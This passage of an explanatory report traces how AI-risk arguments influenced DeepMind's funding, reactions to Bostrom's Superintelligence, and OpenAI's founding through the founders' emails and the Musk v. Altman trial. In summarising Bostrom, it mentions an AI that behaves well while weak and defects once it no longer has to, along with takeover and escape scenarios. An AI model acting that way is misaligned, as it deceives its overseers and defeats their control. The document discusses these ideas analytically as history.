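Google never disclosed who was on the board, which met only once, apparently at the tense gathering at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that Mallaby describes. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, heard DeepMind's plans, and then backed a competitor. Google's general AI principles later replaced the board, and they were loose enough to permit a potentially harmful use if the company judged that the benefits were greater. The military ban eroded, and in 2024 DeepMind employees circulated a letter protesting against the company's military contracts. Hassabis, who had given up control of DeepMind in exchange for the board, has since said that "safety isn't about governance structures" and that a board probably would not do the right thing in a crisis.

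The warnings affected what the founders demanded, and Google agreed to unusual terms to acquire the company. A few years later those terms constrained very little. Because the formal safeguards did not last, the argument that the movement did good by making DeepMind a more careful laboratory has to rely on the beliefs of the people who worked there.

### Could the seed money have come from elsewhere?

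Altman's claim that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded is true in that Yudkowsky made the introduction. How much the introduction mattered depends on whether anyone else would have invested £1.4 million in 2010 or soon afterwards.

Arguably, nobody else would have funded DeepMind. In an interview that Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution* transcribes, Hassabis recalls that almost nobody was working on AI in 2010 and everyone thought it was a dead end. Founders have a reason to exaggerate such scepticism, since it makes them look far-sighted, but investors did turn him down. Before Thiel, the closest Hassabis had come to finding a serious investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who told Mallaby that there was "a deeply religious aspect to AGI". If the likeliest backers were Gammon and Thiel, who paid for conferences about the singularity, ordinary venture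 capitalists probably would not have invested. The movement had brought together wealthy people with unusual beliefs, which was valuable to a company that had nothing else to sell.

On the other hand, the sum was small, and Hassabis was unusually good at persuading people. He had talked a star classmate into joining Elixir and kept that studio going for nearly seven years. At least one other financier, Gammon, was tempted for reasons of his own. The shortage also did not last. By 2012 Hassabis had met Chau, who wanted a larger share of DeepMind than he first offered her. After the Toronto result that autumn, people no longer needed to believe in the singularity to value a team that understood neural networks.

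The Summit most likely saved DeepMind about two years that it would otherwise have spent looking for money or working on a much smaller scale. This head start in 2010 let the founders hire people before Google and Facebook were bidding for them, and it meant that there was an independent company for Google to buy. Without it, Hassabis and Legg might have stayed at the university until the market changed, or taken jobs at a company that could afford the computers, which by 2013 could easily have been Google.

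## How technology executives received Bostrom's Superintelligence

Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014, six months after Google bought DeepMind and seventeen months before Musk and Altman announced OpenAI. The book came too late to influence the first investments in AGI but could have influenced later ones. Ough (2025) says in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter about Bostrom's Oxford institute, that Bostrom had been writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, and that its chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book.

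### The argument of the book

Bostrom considered five routes to superintelligence: writing AI software, copying a scanned human brain into a computer, improving human biology, connecting brains to machines, and organising people and computers into better networks. Having several routes made him more confident that somebody would reach superintelligence. He thought the software route was the most likely to produce a true superintelligence first, and that the successful project might be anything from a huge research programme to a small group.

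He then asks how quickly a system would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He puts the rate of improvement as

dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. While people do all the designing, O grows slowly and so does the system. Once the system does most of its own designing, O rises in proportion to I. If R stays the same, intelligence then doubles at regular intervals. If R falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. But if R also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and progress is steady again. The case for an explosion therefore depends on improvements not getting harder as fast as the system gets better at making them. Bostrom argued that they might well stay easy for a while, for example because a working system could simply be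 given more computers, and he thought a takeoff lasting decades less likely than one lasting months or days.

The speed of the takeoff determines how much a lead matters. If the takeoff lasts a few days, a project that is three months ahead finishes before its nearest rival has started, and might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough of a technological lead to dominate the world. If it lasts thirty years, a three-month lead makes almost no difference, because rivals can copy the project's work, spy on it or hire its staff.

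Most of the rest of the book is about the control problem, which is how the makers of such a system could keep it from acting against them. Bostrom agrees with Yudkowsky and Legg that greater intelligence would not make a machine safer. He also warns that such a system might behave well while it is weak and stop once it no longer has to.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reported surveys in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, but wrote that he would put more probability on later dates than the experts did. The investor Ian Hogarth, in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, noted the 2040 figure and added, with a smiley, that the experts were plausibly at the optimistic end.

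An investor could find reasons to enter the field in Bostrom's argument without distorting it. In his account, the prize is enormous, the leader may take all of it, and a small team might win. Only the control problem counts against entering. But Bostrom's own advice did not encourage people to start AI companies. He wanted developers to collaborate, and society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Goertzel (2015), in a review also called *Superintelligence*, took him to favour heavy regulation, perhaps even restricting the work to a few researchers approved by governments.

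### Hawking, Musk and Gates

Stephen Hawking, who did not run a company, warned about AI before the book appeared, although he is usually listed among its converts. On 1 May 2014, two months before publication, he and three other scientists wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake in history". The Hollywood film *Transcendence* prompted the article, according to a University of Nottingham blog post. In December he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He then lent his name to the subject by signing the open letter of January 2015 and helping to open a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence in 2016.

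Elon Musk, too, was worried about AI before he could have read the book. He already owned shares in DeepMind and had tried to stop its sale. In early August 2014 he tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another post he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). On 24 October, answering a question at MIT, he said "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" and suggested national or international oversight.

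Musk then gave money for safety research in January 2015 and became co-chair of OpenAI that December. In July 2017 he asked the governors of the American states to start regulating AI. The philosopher Don Howard replied that Musk was wrong, and that people who make this argument rarely spell it out in detail. Because Musk both co-chaired OpenAI and called for regulation, it is hard to argue that he only wanted to promote AI or only wanted to slow it down.

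On 28 January 2015, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates how great a threat superintelligence would be. Gates answered that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which could be good if people managed it well, but that a few decades later they would be strong enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned. In the same session, he said he was working with Microsoft on a "personal agent", software to help people remember and find things. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) welcomed him to "the A.I. panic of 2015".

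In March, on a stage in China with Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, Gates said he would highly recommend the book. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes him as saying of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" He did not found an AGI company that year or become a large donor to safety research. His concern seems to have faded, or at least he stopped stressing it. Salvo's *AI Apprehension* reports that a few years later he was looking forward to the longer vacations that AI would allow. His case supports only the belief claim.

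### Altman's two posts

Sam Altman, who had recently taken over the start-up funder Y Combinator, left the fullest record of his response to the book. On 25 February 2015 he published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which opens by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

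Much of the post follows Bostrom's argument. Altman writes that a machine need not be evil to wipe people out, because most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. He compares this to washing our hands, which we do without any ill will towards bacteria. He thinks progress may look slow and then "go vertical". He also recalls learning as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often reach their goals in unpredicted ways, so his interest in the subject began long before Bostrom's book came out in 2014. He writes that the field might be completely off track or one algorithm away from its goal.

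In his second post, of 2 March, Altman called for regulation. A forum linkpost, *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, preserves the full text. He wanted a new American agency to monitor companies' progress and, beyond a certain point, require safeguards such as developing only on computers with no outside connection. The first superhuman system would have to be unable to harm humanity and would be allowed to detect rival systems but not act against them. He admitted that nobody knew how to build any of this. He proposed "lots of funding" for groups that complied. He expected the rules to work partly through finance, since venture firms and large companies do not want to break major laws.

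In an ideal world, Altman wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happens with the first superhuman intelligence will matter a great deal. Bostrom had made a similar recommendation about technologies, that protective ones should arrive before dangerous ones, and Altman applied it to people. This gives a reader who counts himself among the good guys a reason to build such a system, and in May Altman was writing to Musk about doing so. The posts alone don't show that he had this in mind in March, when he still thought superhuman intelligence was probably decades away.

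A footnote to the second post matters more for the rival explanation. In it, Altman says that neural networks and reinforcement learning had both done better than he expected. His examples are software that captions photographs and software, almost certainly DeepMind's, that beats humans at video games it has never seen. So although Altman credited Bostrom with the best account of the danger, his sense of how fast AI was advancing came partly from capability demonstrations.

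Altman thanks seven people for reading his drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who was then working at Baidu under Andrew Ng, one of the best-known sceptics. The others include Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Holden Karnofsky, who was advising wealthy donors on where to give. Altman was getting comments from advocates directly, so not everything he learned from them can be credited to the book.

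### Puerto Rico and the $10 million

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico on the first weekend of January 2015, bringing together people who feared superintelligence and people who built AI. The institute circulated a letter there and made it public on 12 January. The signatories, more than 150 at first, called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and gave its possible benefits as much space as its pitfalls. An attached document listed the research they wanted, including ways to check that a system has been built correctly and to keep control of one that has not.

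Hawking, Musk, DeepMind's founders, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig of Google all signed the letter. So did Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thought one-sided press coverage was maligning his field. The letter drew this range of signatories by committing them to little. People could sign without agreeing that superintelligence was near or dangerous, and the letter did not call for anyone to stop or slow down.

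A few days later Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Ough describes this as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. By July the institute had awarded about $7 million, mostly Musk's money, to 37 research teams. Bostrom received one of the grants, for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre.

Musk's grant for safety research is the clearest decision linked to the book's arguments. It shows that a wealthy person could accept the warning and pay for research on the problem without starting a laboratory. By the end of 2015, however, Musk was also backing a laboratory, with promises of far larger sums. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger close to the rationalist movement, thought its backers had addressed only one of the two dangers Bostrom had warned about. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, opens with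 a parable in which well-meaning people, to keep any one country from monopolising atomic weapons, send every household instructions for a device that destroys a hemisphere if built slightly wrong. Alexander argued that sharing AI widely protects against a selfish owner but makes the control problem worse.

### Those who were not persuaded

Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, said in March 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mark Zuckerberg called such fears "hysterical" and in 2017, according to Salvo, described Musk's predictions as "pretty irresponsible". Larry Page was perhaps the least worried, because he thought digital minds would be a natural and good next step in evolution. His disagreement with Musk was part of the reason for OpenAI's founding.

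Google, Facebook and Baidu were already spending heavily on AI. Page had bought DeepMind for Google, Zuckerberg had hired the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun in December 2013 to set up a research laboratory at Facebook, and Baidu had recruited Ng in May 2014 to lead its research. Any of them might have spent more out of fear of a rival who believed in AGI, but they clearly did not need Bostrom's warning to justify what they were already spending.

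Most researchers were unenthusiastic too. The New Yorker observed that the people who said AI was no problem tended to work in it, at a time when their systems could barely guide a robot through opening a door. Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". In September 2016 he published a rebuttal in MIT Technology Review, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, which blames much of the alarm on Bostrom. He had asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% chose more than twenty-five years, and 25% said never.

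I hesitate to call this a refutation, because twenty-five years from 2016 is 2041, and Bostrom's median expert gave even human-level AI only a 50% chance by 2040. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2050 could agree with most of the book and still choose "more than twenty-five years". Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, but his headline was about whether it was a threat. The survey did show that the press had presented a long-range argument as a warning of imminent danger. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already pointed this out, reporting that leading scientists expected human-level machines this century but thought it very hard to say when.

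### A study of the famous commentators

The sociologist of technology Vassilis Galanos studied the effects of these public warnings in *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019). Galanos compiled a chronology of statements by prominent scientists and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018 and traced them into government documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts", people with real authority in one field who extend it to another. The study found that they systematically shaped the picture of AI as an existential threat, while people who worked on AI were largely absent from the debate. Galanos recommends bringing those specialists into policymaking. In a talk the same year, *AI hype and experts*, Galanos also objected to the surveys behind Bostrom's dates. The objection has some merit, since part of the sample came from conferences on AGI and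 the philosophy of AI.

In a later doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, which adds 25 interviews with British AI specialists, Galanos (2023) goes further and suggests that the warnings worked as publicity. The idea comes from marketing research, which has found that bad publicity can raise sales of a little-known product by making more people aware of it. Galanos does not test this on AI or measure how many investors heard Hawking or changed their plans. Galanos also names deep learning, especially the image-recognition results of 2012, as the trigger of the new wave of hype, which would mean that the warnings amplified an interest that working systems had started.

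The evidence about policy is also weaker than it first appears. Galanos finds Hawking's name in many 2016 proposals to regulate AI, whereas AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* says that US government documents from that year never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. Both can be right, because officials can quote Hawking and still regulate other risks.

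### What the book changed

*Superintelligence* probably changed fewer beliefs than its reputation suggests. Musk and Hawking had spoken or acted on AI risk before the book came out in July 2014, and Altman could draw on his advisers and his memories of Stanford. Bostrom gave them a worked-out argument to point to. Altman's posts use steps from that argument, which is better evidence of the book's influence than a recommendation on Twitter, but they don't show what he would have thought without it.

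The subject became more respectable after *Superintelligence* was published. For years the main texts on it had been blog posts and conference talks, but this was a book by an Oxford philosopher, published by a university press. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) is a long review of the book in an academic journal. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, later worked at Bostrom's institute and then led policy research at OpenAI, a career that would have been hard to imagine in 2005. An executive who said in 2015 that machines might overtake people could cite Gates and Hawking, and could recruit from a small but growing group of researchers who were not embarrassed by the idea. That helped safety research, and it must also have helped anyone trying to start an AGI company.

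It is hard to say how much of this Bostrom caused, because neural networks were improving every few months in 2014 and 2015, and a subject quickly becomes respectable when it starts to work. I suspect the book mattered most to a few people who already had the money or the ambition, because they read in it that the first system would decide everything. The examples of Page, Zuckerberg and Ng show that large investments did not depend on the book. Whether OpenAI depended on it is a separate question that has to be answered from what its founders wrote to one another.

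### Bostrom's later case for speed

In early 2026 Bostrom published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which surprised many people who knew him as the leading theorist of extinction risk. He still thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. But he considers only people alive today, and points out that they will all die anyway, about 170,000 of them every day. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" rather than to Russian roulette.

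In a simplified version of Bostrom's calculation, a person has 40 years left, and a safe superintelligence would give them 1,000. If the chance of disaster is p, building it offers (1 − p) × 1,000 expected years, which is more than 40 if p is below 96%. Waiting may still be better than building now. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so with a 20% risk of disaster, a year's delay is worthwhile if safety research lowers that risk by more than roughly 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom's models also account for discounting, quality of life and diminishing returns. For many parameter settings, he finds it best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though for some it is best to launch at once even at a 95% risk.

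In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI, found the paper infuriating. Bostrom's earlier work rested on the value of the countless people who might live in the future, but here he defers discussion of them to another paper. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom recommend recklessness and then say he was only exploring one perspective. He also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He thinks they would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with a 95% risk of everybody's death, and Bostrom says nothing about asking them. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent first.

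The criticism about future people seems strongest to me, because including them reverses the result for almost any plausible numbers. A ten-year delay would be worth it if it made a long future even slightly more likely. Bostrom says openly that he leaves future people out, though a hurried reader might not notice.

Bostrom's later paper cannot have caused any of the previous decade's investment, but it shows how little his 2014 argument has to change to support moving fast. He still held that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and dangerous, and added the losses that come from waiting. Häggström worries about how Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, will respond to the paper. He thinks Amodei is intelligent enough to see the flaws in its reasoning, but so eager to win the race that it might persuade him anyway.

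## The founding of OpenAI as an answer to Google

In March 2015 Altman called for a government agency to regulate superhuman AI. On 25 May he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should "start a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

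Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and OpenAI's replies to it, made public much of the founders' correspondence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* prints the early messages in order, and Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, summarises the exhibits from the 2026 trial. The founders feared both that a superhuman machine might escape everyone's control, which was Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's main subject, and that it might work as intended but for the wrong owner.

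### A Manhattan Project for AI

In the May email to Musk, Altman's only stated concern was that Google would control advanced AI. He gave no reason for distrusting Google, and he hardly needed to, since Musk had already tried to keep it from acquiring DeepMind. Altman's proposed Manhattan Project for AI would compete with Google, as the original had competed with Nazi Germany.

Altman thought he could recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers. He proposed that a non-profit hold the technology on behalf of the world, while the staff earned what they might at a successful start-up. He also said the laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation".

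By 24 June Altman had a fuller plan. The mission was now "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", which he called the "distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety was to be "a first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, Google's home town. When it was unclear what would be good for the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered "Agree on all".

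Altman also mentioned a public letter on regulation. He suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way, with a message that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He suspected more people would support it by then. The delay may have been good tactics, but it reversed the order of his March blog post, in which regulation was supposed to shape the race from the beginning.

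### The announced billion

In October, Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk. He hoped to sign up Gates within a week or so and expected nothing from Mark Zuckerberg, who had his own laboratory. Altman proposed that he and Musk be the first two members of a Safety Board, which would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

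Musk's November emails contain the clearest private statement that fear of AI led someone to act. If he really believed that AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". He would give the project whatever time was useful, even if that took time away from SpaceX and Tesla. Yet within a few lines he moved from the danger of AI to the danger of DeepMind, proposing to call the project Freemind because it would be the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

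On 20 November Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Two days later Greg Brockman, who was recruiting the first staff, sent Musk a draft announcement. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment because he thought $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

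The $1 billion was a pledge, and Musk chose the amount with an audience in mind. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his own donations at $38 million, and Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) puts them at more than $44 million. By either count, he gave about 4% of the amount he had asked his partners to announce. In 2023, Musk himself put his donations at roughly $100 million. The $1 billion pledge fits this report's definition of hype better than anything the founders wrote about extinction, and Google's budget influenced its size more than Bostrom's book did.

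On 8 December Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract top talent, and he redrafted its opening. His version described AI as an extension of individual human wills and warned against concentrated power. Altman revised it lightly. Neither version mentioned extinction, though in February Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Leaving it out made sense, because the researchers they wanted to hire mostly disliked such talk.

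OpenAI launched on 11 December. That morning Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits "massive counteroffers", and that its staff were cornering them at the field's main annual conference. He asked Musk to let him raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Musk asked whether Ilya Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Sutskever, then at Google, had helped build the image-recognition network that changed the field in 2012. He agreed to join shortly before the announcement. That afternoon Musk told the new staff that their rivals outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin, but we have right on our side".

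The founders' moral case for OpenAI was worth a lot of money in recruiting. The first researchers had accepted salaries of $175,000, and the day after the launch OpenAI added $100,000 each and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. People who turn down offers like that usually believe in what they are joining, and the laboratory could not have hired them otherwise. This makes it hard to separate sincere concern from recruiting in anything the founders wrote for the public.

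### A warning about openness

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and to criticise his new laboratory, OpenAI. Musk and his colleagues had been praising open-source AI in interviews. The correspondent wrote that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem, that it was "actually very dangerous" and that it might increase the risk to the world. The email linked to Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*, published two weeks earlier. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

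Sutskever answered within the hour and summarised the objection accurately. If AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would let an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

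A risk argument had changed how the founders thought about publishing. None of them asked whether a new laboratory might add to the danger in other ways, for example by making DeepMind hurry. Brockman did not hide this change. When a *Wired* fact checker asked in March whether OpenAI gave away all its research, he replied that it did for now but might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology, though he did not mention the part about recruiting.

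### Fear of DeepMind

By February 2016 Musk saw OpenAI mainly as a competitor. He told Sutskever that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" within two to three years was probably above 10%, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Sutskever, who was calmer, answered that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that "we're also doing pretty badly with language right now".

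Two days later Brockman asked Musk how much to offer new staff. "Let's go higher," Musk replied, arguing that DeepMind would beat them unless they hired the best people in the world. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In terms of the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, his enmity towards DeepMind was close to the maximum. He acted on it by raising salaries, which is a fairly harmless way to race but made the whole field more expensive.

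Musk had some doubts about OpenAI. In April he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, to sell it an early supercomputer, and described the laboratory as developing safe AGI "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". By December he worried that OpenAI could not catch up with DeepMind. He told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake because the "sense of urgency is not as high".

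### Computers and control

In 2016 Sutskever thought that large computer clusters helped but mattered less than ideas. In June 2017 he told Musk that this had changed because researchers could now combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train neural networks) in a single experiment. A competitive laboratory therefore needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July he asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible and estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000. He had reason to believe that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware.

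OpenAI (2024) published these emails to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. The emails also show why the founders needed so much money. Sutskever based his case for more hardware on five years of progress in neural networks, and none of his argument depended on AGI being dangerous. Some of his argument was hype. He wrote that within three years robotics "should be completely solved" and AIs should consistently win programming competitions, but neither had happened by 2020.

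Competition was still part of the argument for change. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit company to government project. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

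The founders then spent six weeks arguing about who would own the new company. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. A proposed share table gave him 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. He told Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between them, reported that Brockman and Sutskever insisted on an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI.

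On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints from the court file. They told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay.

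The founders had used the argument against Google, and two of them now used it against Musk. It could be used against anyone who looked likely to win, because it assumes that the winner would have unlimited power and that nobody's good intentions are guaranteed. People who reason this way will tend to keep leaving one another's laboratories to start new ones.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and suggested expanding OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. Brockman replied with the strongest safety language in the released emails, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same message he proposed growing OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and building custom chips and a massive data centre.

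Brockman also said that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. This is direct testimony from 2018 that people offered money because they believed AGI was near. Brockman did not mention any investor who wanted to put money in because AGI was dangerous.

Musk left the board in February 2018. Zilis told him that there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down", but Musk doubted that he could do it. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% without dramatic change, and told its leaders to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI in 2019, and its executives discussed the reasons in emails.

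### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He had launched his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, so he was a competitor as well as a former donor. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, with Musk as the first witness.

Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his account of a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and Musk thought Page was not taking the risks seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Musk also said Google then had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance".

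Musk may well remember the insult correctly, since it matches what others have reported about Page's views. The quarrel is a good explanation of why he agreed to Altman's proposal for a laboratory, but it cannot explain as much as he claimed. By the summer of 2014, before the meeting he described, Musk had already opposed Google's purchase of DeepMind and compared AI to nuclear weapons. Altman did not mention Page when he proposed the laboratory. Musk was also testifying eleven years later, in a case that depended on persuading people that he had founded a charity for humanity's sake.

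Each side accused the other of greed and said it had acted to stand up to Google. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told the jury that Musk had cared about winning the AI race with Google and had never extracted a promise that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the defence also argued that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

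On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. In March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, the judge had said that the early emails conveyed "altruistic motives" and were "highly suggestive", but she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust at all.

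Musk immediately announced an appeal but had not filed a notice of appeal by 10 August, despite several headlines implying that one was under way. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case to that date, explains that he cannot normally appeal yet because his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still open. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which she had not done by 10 August. She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. The appeal that xAI filed in July is in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) confirms.

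### Why they did it

Musk's fear of AI looks genuine, since he expressed it in private as well as in public and made time for it despite a great deal of other work. Judging by how often he returned to the subject, he most feared that Hassabis would control an AGI. That fear still depended on Bostrom's premise that the first superintelligence could give its owner a decisive lead. Anyone who rejects that premise has no reason to fear a laboratory whose AI has just learned to play board games. Musk feared Google in particular because he disliked it, but his belief that the outcome would be permanent came from the risk arguments.

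Altman's motives are harder to judge, because nearly everything he wrote about safety in these emails went to a donor who cared about safety. The Safety Board and the planned bylaw were concrete commitments, and would have been strange to offer a donor who only wanted to beat Google. The emails show his ambition just as clearly, since he wanted to create the *first* general AI and to be one of five people deciding what was good for the world. In August 2018 he wrote that he wasn't doing it for the money and would probably take no shares. He could have wanted both to save the world and to be the one who saved it, and nothing in the record lets us separate the two motives.

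Brockman and Sutskever seem to have worried about safety because they expected to build AGI. In their September 2017 letter they criticised AI experts who dismiss the safety problem "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Sutskever's belief came from watching neural networks improve. Google had offered him a large sum to stay, and without OpenAI he would probably have gone on doing similar work there. Brockman had recently left the payments company Stripe and had a talent for recruiting, so he could easily have started an AI company of some kind.

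Altman might also have backed an AI laboratory without reading Bostrom. He had been interested in AI since university, DeepMind's game-playing software had impressed him, and he ran an organisation whose business was starting companies. But he would have lacked a reason for Musk to join. Before the launch, Musk promised the most money, proposed the $1 billion figure that was made public, and offered to telephone wavering recruits himself. An ordinary start-up would have had to outbid Google for Sutskever, and it could not have asked people to give up several hundred thousand dollars a year for the good of humanity.

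In a limited form, the founding claim holds up better for OpenAI than for most other cases. Some of these people would probably have worked on AGI anyway, but without the risk arguments, a well-known non-profit with AGI as its stated goal, Musk's backing and a group of leading researchers would very likely not have existed in December 2015. It is less clear that Yudkowsky was "critical" to the founding, as Altman wrote in 2023. His name does not appear in the 2015 emails in the archive. He may have influenced Altman through Bostrom's book, or through Luke Muehlhauser of Yudkowsky's institute, who commented on Altman's blog posts in spring 2015. OpenAI's grant from the safety-minded foundation Open Philanthropy came in 2017, well after the decision to start OpenAI.

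In his first email, Altman assumed that AI was going to happen anyway, which makes who builds it look like the only choice left. Nobody in the released correspondence asked him how soon it would happen without them, or whether a second laboratory would make it happen sooner. DeepMind began bidding against them within a day of OpenAI's founding.

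## Safety-minded donors, Anthropic, and the movement's dispute over its own part

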